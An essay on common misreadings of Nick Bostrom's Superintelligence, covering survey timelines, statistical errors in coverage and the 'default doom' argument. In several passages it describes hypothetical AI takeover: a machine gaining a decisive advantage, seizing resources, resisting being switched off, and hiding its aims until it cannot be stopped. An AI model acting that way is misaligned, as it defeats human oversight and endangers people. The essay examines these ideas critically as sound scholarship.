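# Common Misreadings of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence in Popular Coverage

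## What the book argues and how the public met it

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, and what people could do beforehand to make the result a good one. At the time, Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for research on threats to humanity's survival. Oxford University Press published the hardback in Britain on 3 July 2014, according to the page *Superintelligence* (2014) from the Oxford Martin School, to which he also belonged. The American release followed in September; that July, BillK (2014), a subscriber to the ExI mailing list, reported Amazon's date as 3 September.

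The book roughly follows its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the academic journal *Futures*, divides it into the routes by which superintelligence might arise, the case that its arrival would be dangerous, and possible ways to make it safe. How much space Bostrom gives each subject may surprise anyone who knows the book from the press. Of the 260 pages of main text, about four cover when experts expect machines to match people, and the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" takes up twelve. The chapters on control and strategy begin on page 127 and fill the rest, a little over half of the book.

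The book covers more than computers. Bostrom considers five possible routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run it as software; the biological improvement of human minds, for instance by selecting embryos; brain-computer interfaces; and better networks and organisations. He thinks artificial intelligence is the most likely route, and most of the later chapters are about it.

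### The terms

On page 22 of the first edition, Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it excels only at chess.

Human-level machine intelligence is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It means a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Bostrom takes the phrase from surveys in which researchers estimated when such a machine would exist, so the dates in those surveys refer to human-level machine intelligence. Superintelligence would come later, if it came.

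Bostrom calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He distinguishes how long a takeoff lasts from when it begins. Someone can believe that human-level machines are very far off and still expect a quick takeoff. He uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a rapid takeoff driven by the system improving itself.

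A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second half of that definition is easy to forget, but it includes futures in which people survive. The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence acts as its makers would want.

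### The argument

Bostrom's reasoning about takeoff rests on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Human nutrition is an example of high recalcitrance: a better diet makes malnourished people cleverer, but extra food on top of an adequate diet only makes them fatter. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort to improve a machine. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine supplies most of it. Each gain in its ability then adds to the effort behind the next gain, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as steeply. Bostrom concedes that the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is only qualitative until someone works out how to measure both, but he still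 thinks a slow takeoff is improbable.

In the book's main argument, the first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could effectively oppose it. The future would then depend on the machine's final goals. High intelligence does not guarantee humane goals (the orthogonality thesis), and a pointless goal such as calculating the digits of pi is much easier to program than human flourishing. With almost any goal, the machine would probably have reason to gather resources and remove threats (instrumental convergence), and humans need many of those resources to live. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, one that could well follow if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

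*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a server of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is a careful summary that still goes slightly wrong. It keeps both hedges in Bostrom's conclusion, that the intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default. But it defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilisation and leaves out the other half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development.

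Bostrom treats the control problem as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party appoints another to act for it and cannot be sure of the other's loyalty. A sponsor who hires programmers faces the ordinary version, and precautions such as background checks and auditors help. A project that builds a superintelligence faces the same problem with the machine itself, and the usual method of testing before release fails because a machine able to plan could behave well for as long as it was being tested. Bostrom sorts the remedies into capability control, which limits what the machine can do (by sealing it off from the outside world, for example), and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He thinks the remedy has to be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the machine could prevent any correction.

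Other researchers' criticism focused mostly on the takeoff. As Brundage reports, the economist Robin Hanson holds that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that technologies advance faster when more money is spent on them and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, suggested that growing complexity might limit machines, perhaps in the same way it limits human minds. Brundage concludes that Bostrom established the intelligence explosion as a possibility worth studying now but left open whether it would happen. That seems right, because the speed of the takeoff depends on how recalcitrance behaves near the human level, which can't be determined from the ratio.

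### What Bostrom wanted the book to do

Bostrom did not present any of this as settled. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes on page viii, adding that he has likely overlooked considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. He says he placed every "might", "may" and "probably" in the text deliberately, but makes this general admission as well because those qualifiers are not enough. He also says he finds the rival views in the literature substantially worse, above all the default view that people can safely ignore the subject for now. The preface therefore gives journalists no basis for reporting the book's claims as certain, and little basis for using Bostrom's modesty to dismiss them.

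In the same preface, Bostrom warns readers against mistaking an unfamiliar thought for "the most similar-sounding cliché available in their cultural larders". Much of the coverage over the next few years made this mistake.

In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Andy Fitch asked Bostrom which readers and responses he had had in mind for the book. Bostrom said he wanted more people to take seriously the idea that success in AI research would arguably be the most important event in human history and would carry an existential risk. He also wanted to break the control problem into smaller pieces so that researchers could see what to work on, and to give a fuller picture to anyone hoping to think realistically about humanity's future. He considered the first objective achieved by then, since many people were worried, and thought the task was now to direct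 that worry usefully. He replied "Panic is not what we need" when Fitch remarked that the bleakest scenarios might have caused more panic had readers been able to picture them.

He had another reason for wanting a calm reception. He told Fitch he feared that AI developers, if cast as villains, might unite in denying that there was any risk. An alarming headline could provoke that reaction even when the article was sound.

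### Readers at second hand

The book is hard to read. Bostrom writes in the preface that he tried to make it easy but doesn't think he quite succeeded. He had an earlier version of himself in mind as the reader, and he adds that this might "prove a narrow demographic". Most people who have an opinion about the book formed it from other sources.

In an early example of how the public met the book, a member of the community weblog MetaFilter introduced it on 16 September 2014 in a post called *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014). The post begins with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and offers the book as detailed support for "your fears of Skynet", the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It then links to a review in *Reason* magazine and to an excerpt in *Slate* headlined "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The excerpt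 is a fairly dry philosophical discussion of how intelligence relates to goals. Anyone who followed the links would have reached Bostrom's own prose only in that excerpt, after reading the Skynet comparison and the headline.

His publisher did something similar, though more mildly. *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview on Oxford University Press's blog, mentions *The Terminator* in its first sentence, and Bostrom first answers that present-day AIs are mostly specialized systems that play chess, rank search results or transcribe speech. Elon Musk's tweet about the book in August 2014 became a news story itself. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a long New Yorker profile, has a lurid title but gives a sober account of Bostrom's contribution, which was to apply the discipline of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. Ten years after the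 book came out, a Quillette retrospective (2024) still mentions Skynet between a sentence on Bostrom's intelligence explosion and one on his decisive strategic advantage.

Some readers at the time noticed that the book differed from its reputation. In 2017 a reviewer of the paperback for the journal *Information Research* traced the stir of 2014 to "the rather horrendous scenario attributed to it by popular journalism", in which intelligent robots control the world and design ever cleverer versions of themselves. He also complained that Bostrom draws consequences from assumptions with little evidence behind them, and he advised the casual reader to try a few reviews instead. Brundage, who admired the book, had already written that "mischaracterizations of his ideas" abounded in the media. His example was a run of opinion pieces that treated the weakness of current AI as a refutation of Bostrom,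 although Bostrom's case for starting safety research early allows that superintelligence may be decades away.

The two academics had opposite opinions of the book but saw the same problem in its coverage. Neither man counted articles, so their remarks don't measure how common the distortions were.

### Three verdicts

In this comparison with the book, popular coverage means news reports, magazine reviews, interviews, opinion pieces and excerpts, along with their headlines and pictures. It excludes academic literature, so Brundage and the *Information Research* reviewer are sources on the coverage, not part of it. A reading of the book in this coverage can relate to the text in one of three ways.

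A newspaper headline such as "Only computers can ever become superintelligent, says Oxford philosopher" (an invented example) would contradict what Bostrom wrote. He discusses brain emulation and genetic enhancement at length as other routes to superintelligence, so even a charitable reading could not make the headline accurate.

A paraphrase of the book has a dropped condition if it leaves out a qualifier on which the text depends. "The first superintelligent machine will decide the fate of humanity" sounds like Bostrom, but he ties that outcome to the machine's gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He says this might well happen, and he also gives a whole chapter to the possibility of a world with many competing powers. The sentence would be accurate if it included the condition. A missing qualifier matters this much only if Bostrom would have to withdraw or weaken the claim without it.

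A fair paraphrase can be blunter than the text if it reports the meaning accurately. For example, "Bostrom thinks engineers need a way to control a superintelligent machine before they build one" is blunter than anything on page 129, but it matches what he says there.

The verdicts concern only whether a piece represents Bostrom's view accurately. Hanson may be right that no single project could outpace the rest of the world, and a columnist who described Bostrom's view correctly and then sided with Hanson would have written a fair paraphrase. A writer who shared all of Bostrom's fears could still contradict what he wrote. Headlines and pictures need separate verdicts from the articles they accompany, since a faithful summary can appear under a headline that conflicts with it. In a published excerpt, the prose is Bostrom's own, so only the headline, the picture and the choice of passage can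 mislead.

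## Whether the book says superintelligence is near

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence could be quick, so a hurried reader can easily conclude that he expects superintelligence soon. He is much less definite about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, and he considers dates from the 2020s to beyond 2100. Some of the coverage confused the speed of the takeoff with the arrival date, and made his claim that the takeoff could take only days sound like a claim that it could start at any time.

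Bostrom contributed to the confusion with an image in chapter 1. He compares progress to a railway line on which human-level machine intelligence is one stop, "Humanville Station", and superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance further on. He thinks the train will probably "swoosh right by" Humanville. The image concerns the gap between the two levels of intelligence and doesn't predict when either will be reached.

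### The dates in chapter 1

In chapter 1, Bostrom notes that people have expected machines with general human intelligence since the 1940s, often in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since moved a year later every year. He thinks twenty years appeals to forecasters for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It is close enough to get attention and far enough away to leave room for unknown breakthroughs. It may also be about as long as forecasters have left in their careers, which limits how much a wrong guess can hurt them. He doesn't conclude that such machines will never come, only that the work was harder than the pioneers thought, which leaves open how hard it is.

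On page 21, Bostrom concludes from surveys of experts that we may reasonably give human-level machines "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and a "non-trivial chance" of arriving "considerably sooner or much later". He adds that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards. He calls this a weak conclusion, reasonable at least until better data or analysis is available, and says the surveys don't support a strong one. A reporter could shorten the passage to "possibly by mid-century, possibly much sooner or much later" without losing anything important. "By mid-century" alone would leave out the later dates, which Bostrom means as seriously as the early ones.

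### The expert survey

The survey Bostrom relied on most was one he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, reported in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked each expert for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. They also told the experts to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who thought a ruinous war likely would have to disregard that possibility when choosing the years.

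Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, organised by Müller, and many of them were critical of large claims about the field. The second had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The other two were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) answered. The years in the table are medians, so half of those who gave a year chose an earlier one and half a later one.

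| Group | Asked | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Top-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined row leans early. The artificial general intelligence group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and its members had chosen to attend a conference devoted to building such machines. The other three groups put the 50% year at 2048 or 2050, eight to ten years after the combined figure. The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". For the 90% question, 28 people did so, and counting them could only push that date later. Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, who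 called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who hadn't replied expected later dates, but they admit that three answers can't settle much.

Bostrom thought his respondents left too little room for delay in the arrival of human-level machines. He considered a 10% chance that such machines would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, too low. But he expected superintelligence to follow them sooner than the respondents did. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. For the top-cited authors the figures were 5% and 50%. Articles are therefore wrong to place Bostrom on the early side of expert opinion about the arrival date, but right to say that he expected a quick takeoff.

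The survey paper is blunter than the book. Its closing section states that "the experts think that superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades". That overstates how soon the top-cited group expected it, since they gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050 and of superintelligence thirty years after that. A journalist who read the paper but skipped chapter 1 would have seen Bostrom make a much stronger claim than he does on page 21 of the book. Müller and Bostrom (2025) put the paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, online again in August 2025, and anyone who finds it there could mistake answers from 2012 and 2013 for current opinion.

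Some coverage summarized the survey fairly. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reports that most experts expect strong machine intelligence before the century is over, "assuming current trends continue", which keeps a version of the survey's condition. The date in a HuffPost headline about doom, "within a century", is also compatible with the survey.

### Bailey's ten percent

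Ronald Bailey's review of the book for the American magazine *Reason*, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, misstates a survey result. Bailey writes that "about 10 percent of AI researchers believe" human-level machines will exist within the "next 10 years", that half expect them by the middle of the century, and that nearly all expect them by its end.

The book reports that the median respondent gave a 10% probability of human-level machines by 2022. In other words, half the experts thought the chance was at least 10%. Bailey presented this probability as the share of experts who believed such machines would arrive by then.

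Two imaginary panels of 100 experts show how different the statements are. If all 100 experts on the first panel put the probability that the machines will arrive by 2022 at exactly 10%, the median year for a 10% probability is 2022, as in the survey, but none of them believes the machines will arrive by then. If ten experts on the second panel are certain that the machines will arrive by 2022 and the other ninety are certain that they won't arrive this century, one expert in ten believes in the early date, as in Bailey's sentence, but the median year for a 10% probability is after 2100.

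His claim about the middle of the century is better supported. Half the respondents gave a probability of at least 50% by 2040, and half the top-cited authors did so by 2050, which is close to believing it will happen by then. "Nearly all" by the end of the century doesn't follow from the medians. Half the respondents who gave a year were 90% confident by 2075, but the medians provide little information about the rest.

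In the LessWrong thread *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, one commenter pointed out the error and gave the correct reading. Another replied that Bailey's number might still be roughly right, citing a graph in the survey paper that plots the share of experts who had reached 10%, 50% or 90% confidence by each date. Reading the graph by eye, this commenter estimated that one expert in ten was 50% confident of human-level machines by about 2020, and one in ten was 90% confident by about 2030. So perhaps one in ten thought them 70% likely by 2025, which is close to what Bailey wrote. The commenter suspected that Bailey had arrived at the right number by accident. The first commenter conceded the point and wished for the raw data.

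This defense of Bailey's sentence is plausible but rough, because it depends on reading a small graph by eye and then guessing at a curve between two others. If "believe" means "think more likely than not", the 50% curve is enough by itself, and the sentence may be roughly true of the people who answered. But it still contradicts what Bostrom reported, if only slightly, because the 10% was a probability and Bailey applied it to the researchers. Adding a qualifier would not fix that.

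In the next sentence of the review, Bailey writes that the takeoff "could then happen in days, hours, or even seconds". Seconds are shorter than anything in Bostrom's account of a fast takeoff, but Bailey's "then" correctly places the takeoff after the arrival of human-level machines. Because the two claims are so close together, a reader could remember "next 10 years" and "seconds", forget "then", and come away with the impression Bostrom tries to prevent in chapter 1.

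The security company Sophos made the same mistake about a different question. Its 2015 headline, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat*, evidently rests on the survey's 18% figure for an "extremely bad" outcome. That figure is the average probability the respondents gave, and it would be the same if every one of them gave such an outcome an 18% chance. The answers also varied widely between groups, averaging 24% in the artificial general intelligence group, 8% among the top-cited authors and 6% in the Greek association.

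### The bomb

The book's most widely repeated line comes near its end, where Bostrom compares people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". A Guardian headline used this comparison but omitted his statement a few lines later that we "have little idea when the detonation will occur".

Bostrom's point in this passage is that humanity is unprepared. The sentence after his comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb, which the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) printed, describes the mismatch between the power of the plaything and the immaturity of the children's conduct. He then writes that humanity is not ready for superintelligence and "will not be ready for a long time". Preparation is urgent because it would take so long. If solving the control problem needs several decades and nobody can say when the machines will come, it makes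 sense to start now even if they turn out to be sixty years away.

Bostrom's wording does allow the reading that superintelligence is near. After saying that nobody knows when the bomb will go off, he adds that anyone who holds it to an ear can hear "a faint ticking sound", which suggests that a timer is already running. The headline fairly paraphrases what he says about human immaturity. But many people would read a bomb in a headline as a claim about timing, and read that way, the headline leaves out a condition. Bostrom's ticking image makes the omission more understandable.

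Printing the full quotation did not always prevent the misreading. The New Yorker put the bomb metaphor and the sentence about timing side by side, and the result is accurate. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* also prints both, but it first asks whether readers will live long enough to be enslaved by artificial intelligence and says that Bostrom "has often made headlines with predictions that you might". He gives a sizeable chance of human-level machines by mid-century, so "might" is defensible as a matter of dates, but "predictions" is not defensible because the quotation that follows contradicts it.

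### Moore's law

In "The Myth of AI", a discussion on Edge.org, the physicist Lee Smolin said he was puzzled by people who worried about a coming AI or singularity, because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If he were right, the case for worry would rest entirely on that trend continuing.

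Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the control problem, answered in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He wrote that some parts of AI had advanced quickly and others had not, and that most had no agreed measure of progress that could be plotted. He and Bostrom therefore kept very wide ranges for the arrival of human-level machines. He cited the medians for the top-cited authors, 2024, 2050 and 2070, and said that he and Bostrom put more weight on later years than those scientists did. The two did not think human-level machines were likely "in the next decade or two", but they wanted safety research to start early because they thought it might need several decades.

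The book supports Muehlhauser on the main point. Bostrom says at the start of chapter 1 that he is not writing about "exponential growth", and a few pages later he adds that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past economic growth. Bostrom's complaint about late dates is narrower than Muehlhauser's summary of it, since his example is the experts' 90% figure. A reader could agree with Bostrom that 2075 is too early for near-certainty and still accept the experts' 50% year. As a description of the book, Smolin's remark contradicts the text, though Muehlhauser allows that Smolin and others may have been answering arguments they had heard elsewhere.

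Two things help explain the mistake. The same chapter opens with several pages on the history of economic growth, including a graph of world output that stays flat for thousands of years and then shoots upwards, and a calculation that another jump like the industrial revolution would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom says he puts little weight on this material, but it is the first thing a reader sees. He had also made nearly the argument Smolin attacked in an earlier paper, which fits Smolin's criticism far better than the book does. That 1998 paper, summarised in an online archive of AI predictions by Boys Who Cried AI, combined estimates of the brain's computing capacity with Moore's law to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

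### Etzioni's survey

The most direct challenge on timing came from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In September 2016 he argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence for when human-level machines would arrive came from surveys, and he reported a survey of his own.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for long and significant work, when "we will achieve Superintelligence". It defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows (41%) who replied, none chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20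 (25%) chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and on that basis 92.5% of the respondents saw no threat worth worrying about now.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni had counted this as evidence that he wasn't concerned. They quoted Bostrom's statement that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict its date with precision. They also argued that Etzioni's numbers agreed with Bostrom's. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level machines, so most researchers would expect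 superintelligence later still. Etzioni had not asked the fellows about danger. Bostrom had asked his respondents, and more than half of the top-cited group gave at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

Dafoe and Russell are more accurate about the book than Etzioni. He was right that Bostrom's dates came mostly from surveys, but wrong to think that late dates weaken the argument, which is about what would follow if superintelligence were built. His article contradicts the book on that point. The real disagreement is over whether a danger more than 25 years away deserves work today. Dafoe and Russell compare it to climate change, whose slowness is not a reason to ignore it. This fairly answers the claim that 25 years is too far away to matter, although climate scientists can measure a process already under way, while Bostrom was writing in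 2014 about a machine nobody had built.

Etzioni's critics passed over one result in his survey. A quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come, while only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents answered "never" when asked by what year human-level machines would be 50% likely. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that Bostrom's panels were friendlier to the idea than senior AI researchers in general. The top-cited group is also too small to provide strong evidence, since only 29 people in it answered and "more than half" could be as few as fifteen.

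In a November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. His article was more careful than the rebuttals Brundage had complained about a year earlier, but it too argued against a prediction that Bostrom had not made.

### The dates in 2026

In later interviews, Bostrom distinguished between when human-level AI would arrive and how quickly superintelligence would follow. On Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017), he spoke of "considerable uncertainty as to the time scales" and said that human-level AI was probably not coming for a while, but superintelligence would probably follow shortly after.

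Some well-placed researchers now expect superintelligence much sooner than the people Bostrom surveyed. Reed (2026) summarises an interview recorded on 29 June 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, who thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. That would be about 2029, some two decades before the date by which the top-cited authors gave a 50% chance of human-level machines, an easier standard. Three days later, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for much broader expectations. He thinks artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and Wiblin reports that he recommends work that would be useful whether it arrives next year or after 2040. On the separate question of takeoff, Ord finds it credible that AI systems improving themselves will set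 off an intelligence explosion, but he doubts that they will.

The sentence on page 21 still fits this range, since Bostrom allowed for both "considerably sooner" and "much later". Friendly commentators corrected the press by saying that human-level machines were decades away, and that claim has held up less well. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that the greatest risks from AI were "several decades away", but twelve years later a serious researcher can suggest that superintelligence itself is two or three years away. Muehlhauser may still be correct if Ord is right, but he replaced the newspapers' early date with a late one, whereas Bostrom had declined to choose. Bostrom's preference for later dates than the experts gave now looks like the weaker part of his chapter, though the 90% date it concerned is still half a century away.

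In *Book Review*, the technologist Terence Eden checks some of the book's smaller forecasts after rereading it in 2026. He notes that Bostrom expected Go programs to beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their 2012 rate, and that AlphaGo had mastered the game by the end of 2016. He disputes Bostrom's claim that a machine with an adult's grasp of natural language would already have general human intelligence or be a very short step from it, arguing that computers now interpret language well but general intelligence has not followed. That judgment may be premature, since the step would be fairly short if Irving's estimate of two or three years is right.

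Bostrom is more definite about present AI than he was about the future in 2014. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site watson, he says that some existing systems come close to human level and talk in very natural language. He thinks the way they arrived was better than he might have feared, because year-by-year improvement made it easier for people to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, whereas a sudden discovery would have left far less time to prepare. These remarks concern progress toward human level and don't change the book's position on the speed of the takeoff after that point.

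Headline writers could also mistake Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The "timing" in the title refers to when people ought to develop and deploy it, and Bostrom weighs the risk of catastrophe against the lives that earlier medical advances might save. As IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) explains, his models under some assumptions favour moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then pausing before full deployment.

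## Whether the book says catastrophe is certain

In chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argues that building a superintelligence could well end in existential catastrophe. Some coverage reported this as a forecast, but he gives no probability of catastrophe in the chapter. On page 115 he writes that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. A page later he admits that the reasoning has loose ends.

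### The argument step by step

Bostrom begins by arguing that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and could then form a singleton, his word for a single authority with no rival in the world. What happens next would depend on its final goal, which, "absent a special effort", may be something as pointless as calculating the digits of pi.

Even a machine with a goal as harmless-sounding as calculating pi would likely try to acquire more resources for its calculations, and people are made of atoms it could use. Bostrom concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

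Bostrom hedges each step of his argument, and the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. Suppose a reader thinks it 60% likely that the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, 70% likely that such a machine has inhuman goals, and 80% likely that those goals then lead to catastrophe. The chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out catastrophes that happen in some other way, but it shows how a reader can think each step probable and the whole sequence improbable.

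The argument is also conditional. It applies only if somebody builds a superintelligent machine, the takeoff is fast enough for one machine to get far ahead of its rivals, and the builders haven't solved the control problem by then.

Bostrom uses "default" to describe what could well follow if nobody made a special effort to solve the control problem. He doesn't predict that nobody will, just as calling English a phone's default language isn't a prediction that the owner will keep it. At the start of chapter 9, on page 127, he asks whether there is some way to avoid the default outcome, and he spends most of the rest of the book looking for one.

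### Objections to the steps

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) disputes the idea of a decisive lead in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He expects many artificial agents of varying ability to develop side by side under human guidance. They would restrain any unfriendly outlier, much as human communities restrain their malevolent members, so no single machine could decide everyone's future. Robin Hanson also doubts that one project would outpace the world.

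This is a good objection to the default argument, but it doesn't make the future safe. Agar's argument requires the machines to be mostly friendly as well as numerous. Bostrom described a world of many competing machines in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an August 2014 HuffPost interview with Kathleen Miles. He said people could copy a digital mind in a minute, so such minds might multiply until their incomes fell to subsistence level, which would probably be too low for a biological human to live on. Humans could then no longer support themselves by working and "most likely, would die out". But if social structures held, some humans could become enormously rich from the capital they owned. Without a decisive lead, the outcome depends on economics and institutions rather than one machine's goals.

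Agar also doubts that the machine's goals would be inhuman. He points out that agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out in the world, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as a New Zealand city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines with goals of their own to be clumsy, so that people will notice a bad goal early. If a system meant to study the causes of cancer instead had the goal of spreading the disease, people would notice when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Its programmers could then rewrite the code responsible.

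The cancer example works only if the machine reveals its aims while it is still weak. Bostrom thinks a capable machine might conceal them until nobody could stop it. The idea of rewriting the code is also less plausible now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, argued in 2025 that developers can't repair a modern system this way, because its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set during training and no line of code contains the goal.

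But the same change in technology weakens Bostrom's example. He compared the difficulty of programming a humane goal with that of programming a machine to calculate the digits of pi, but developers now train their systems on human writing instead of writing the goals themselves. Current practice is closer to Agar's other suggestion, taken from the computer scientist Alan Turing, of educating machines as people educate children. How reliably this works is still uncertain. Bostrom's claim that inhuman goals are easier to produce is less obvious than it looked in 2014, though nobody has shown it to be false.

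Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal could use a lot of resources. Miles asked him whether programmers could tell an AI to make no more than 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom answered that it would still try to maximise the probability of having made exactly the right number. It could count them again, or build a more accurate counting machine, perhaps the size of a planet.

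Bostrom's reasoning is easier to see with a little algebra. Suppose the AI wants exactly one million paperclips and values success at 1 and failure at 0. After making them, it is nearly certain that it has succeeded, with a small remaining doubt ε. If another count would reduce the doubt by some amount δ, the two options are worth:

stop now: 1 − ε

count again: 1 − ε + δ

Counting again is better whenever δ is greater than zero. The AI never becomes completely certain, so it never has a reason to stop. Bostrom finds that a looser target, between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, fails for the same reason. He finds that an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success also fails, because the first such plan it thinks of might use up everything.

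The calculation assumes that the AI loses nothing by counting again. If its goal included a penalty c for each further action that affected the world, it would stop as soon as δ was smaller than c. Bostrom accepts this. On page 123 he makes an exception for an AI whose goal penalises plans with excessively wide effects, and on the next page he says he isn't claiming that the problem has no solution. He claims that it is much easier to convince yourself you have a solution than to find one.

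The drive for unlimited resources applies to agents that maximise and give no weight to avoiding side effects. Whether advanced AI will be like that is a question of fact. The reviewer in Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* complained that Bostrom reaches such conclusions "on the basis of no empirical evidence", which has some force here, since in 2014 he had no general-purpose AI agents to observe. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes a weaker objection, that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on a survival instinct. His pi machine protects itself because it can't calculate digits after someone has switched it off.

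### Good outcomes and remedies

Bostrom writes in the preface that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protected human values, and would have strong reason to do so. He adds that the control problem looks quite difficult and that we will probably get only one chance. His summary of expert opinion on page 21, which Brundage quotes in full, lists "extremely good outcomes" and outcomes as bad as human extinction among those with a significant chance of occurring.

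Bostrom also expects most failures to fall short of existential catastrophe. He calls these failures benign (pp. 119–120), and his examples include a project that runs out of money and an AI that never becomes superintelligent. He thinks benign failures are bound to happen many times. A malignant failure is one that does cause an existential catastrophe, and it can only happen to a project that got nearly everything else right. Because it ends the chance to try again, the number of malignant failures will be "either zero or one". Nobody can therefore estimate the risk by counting past cases, which is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the odds, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

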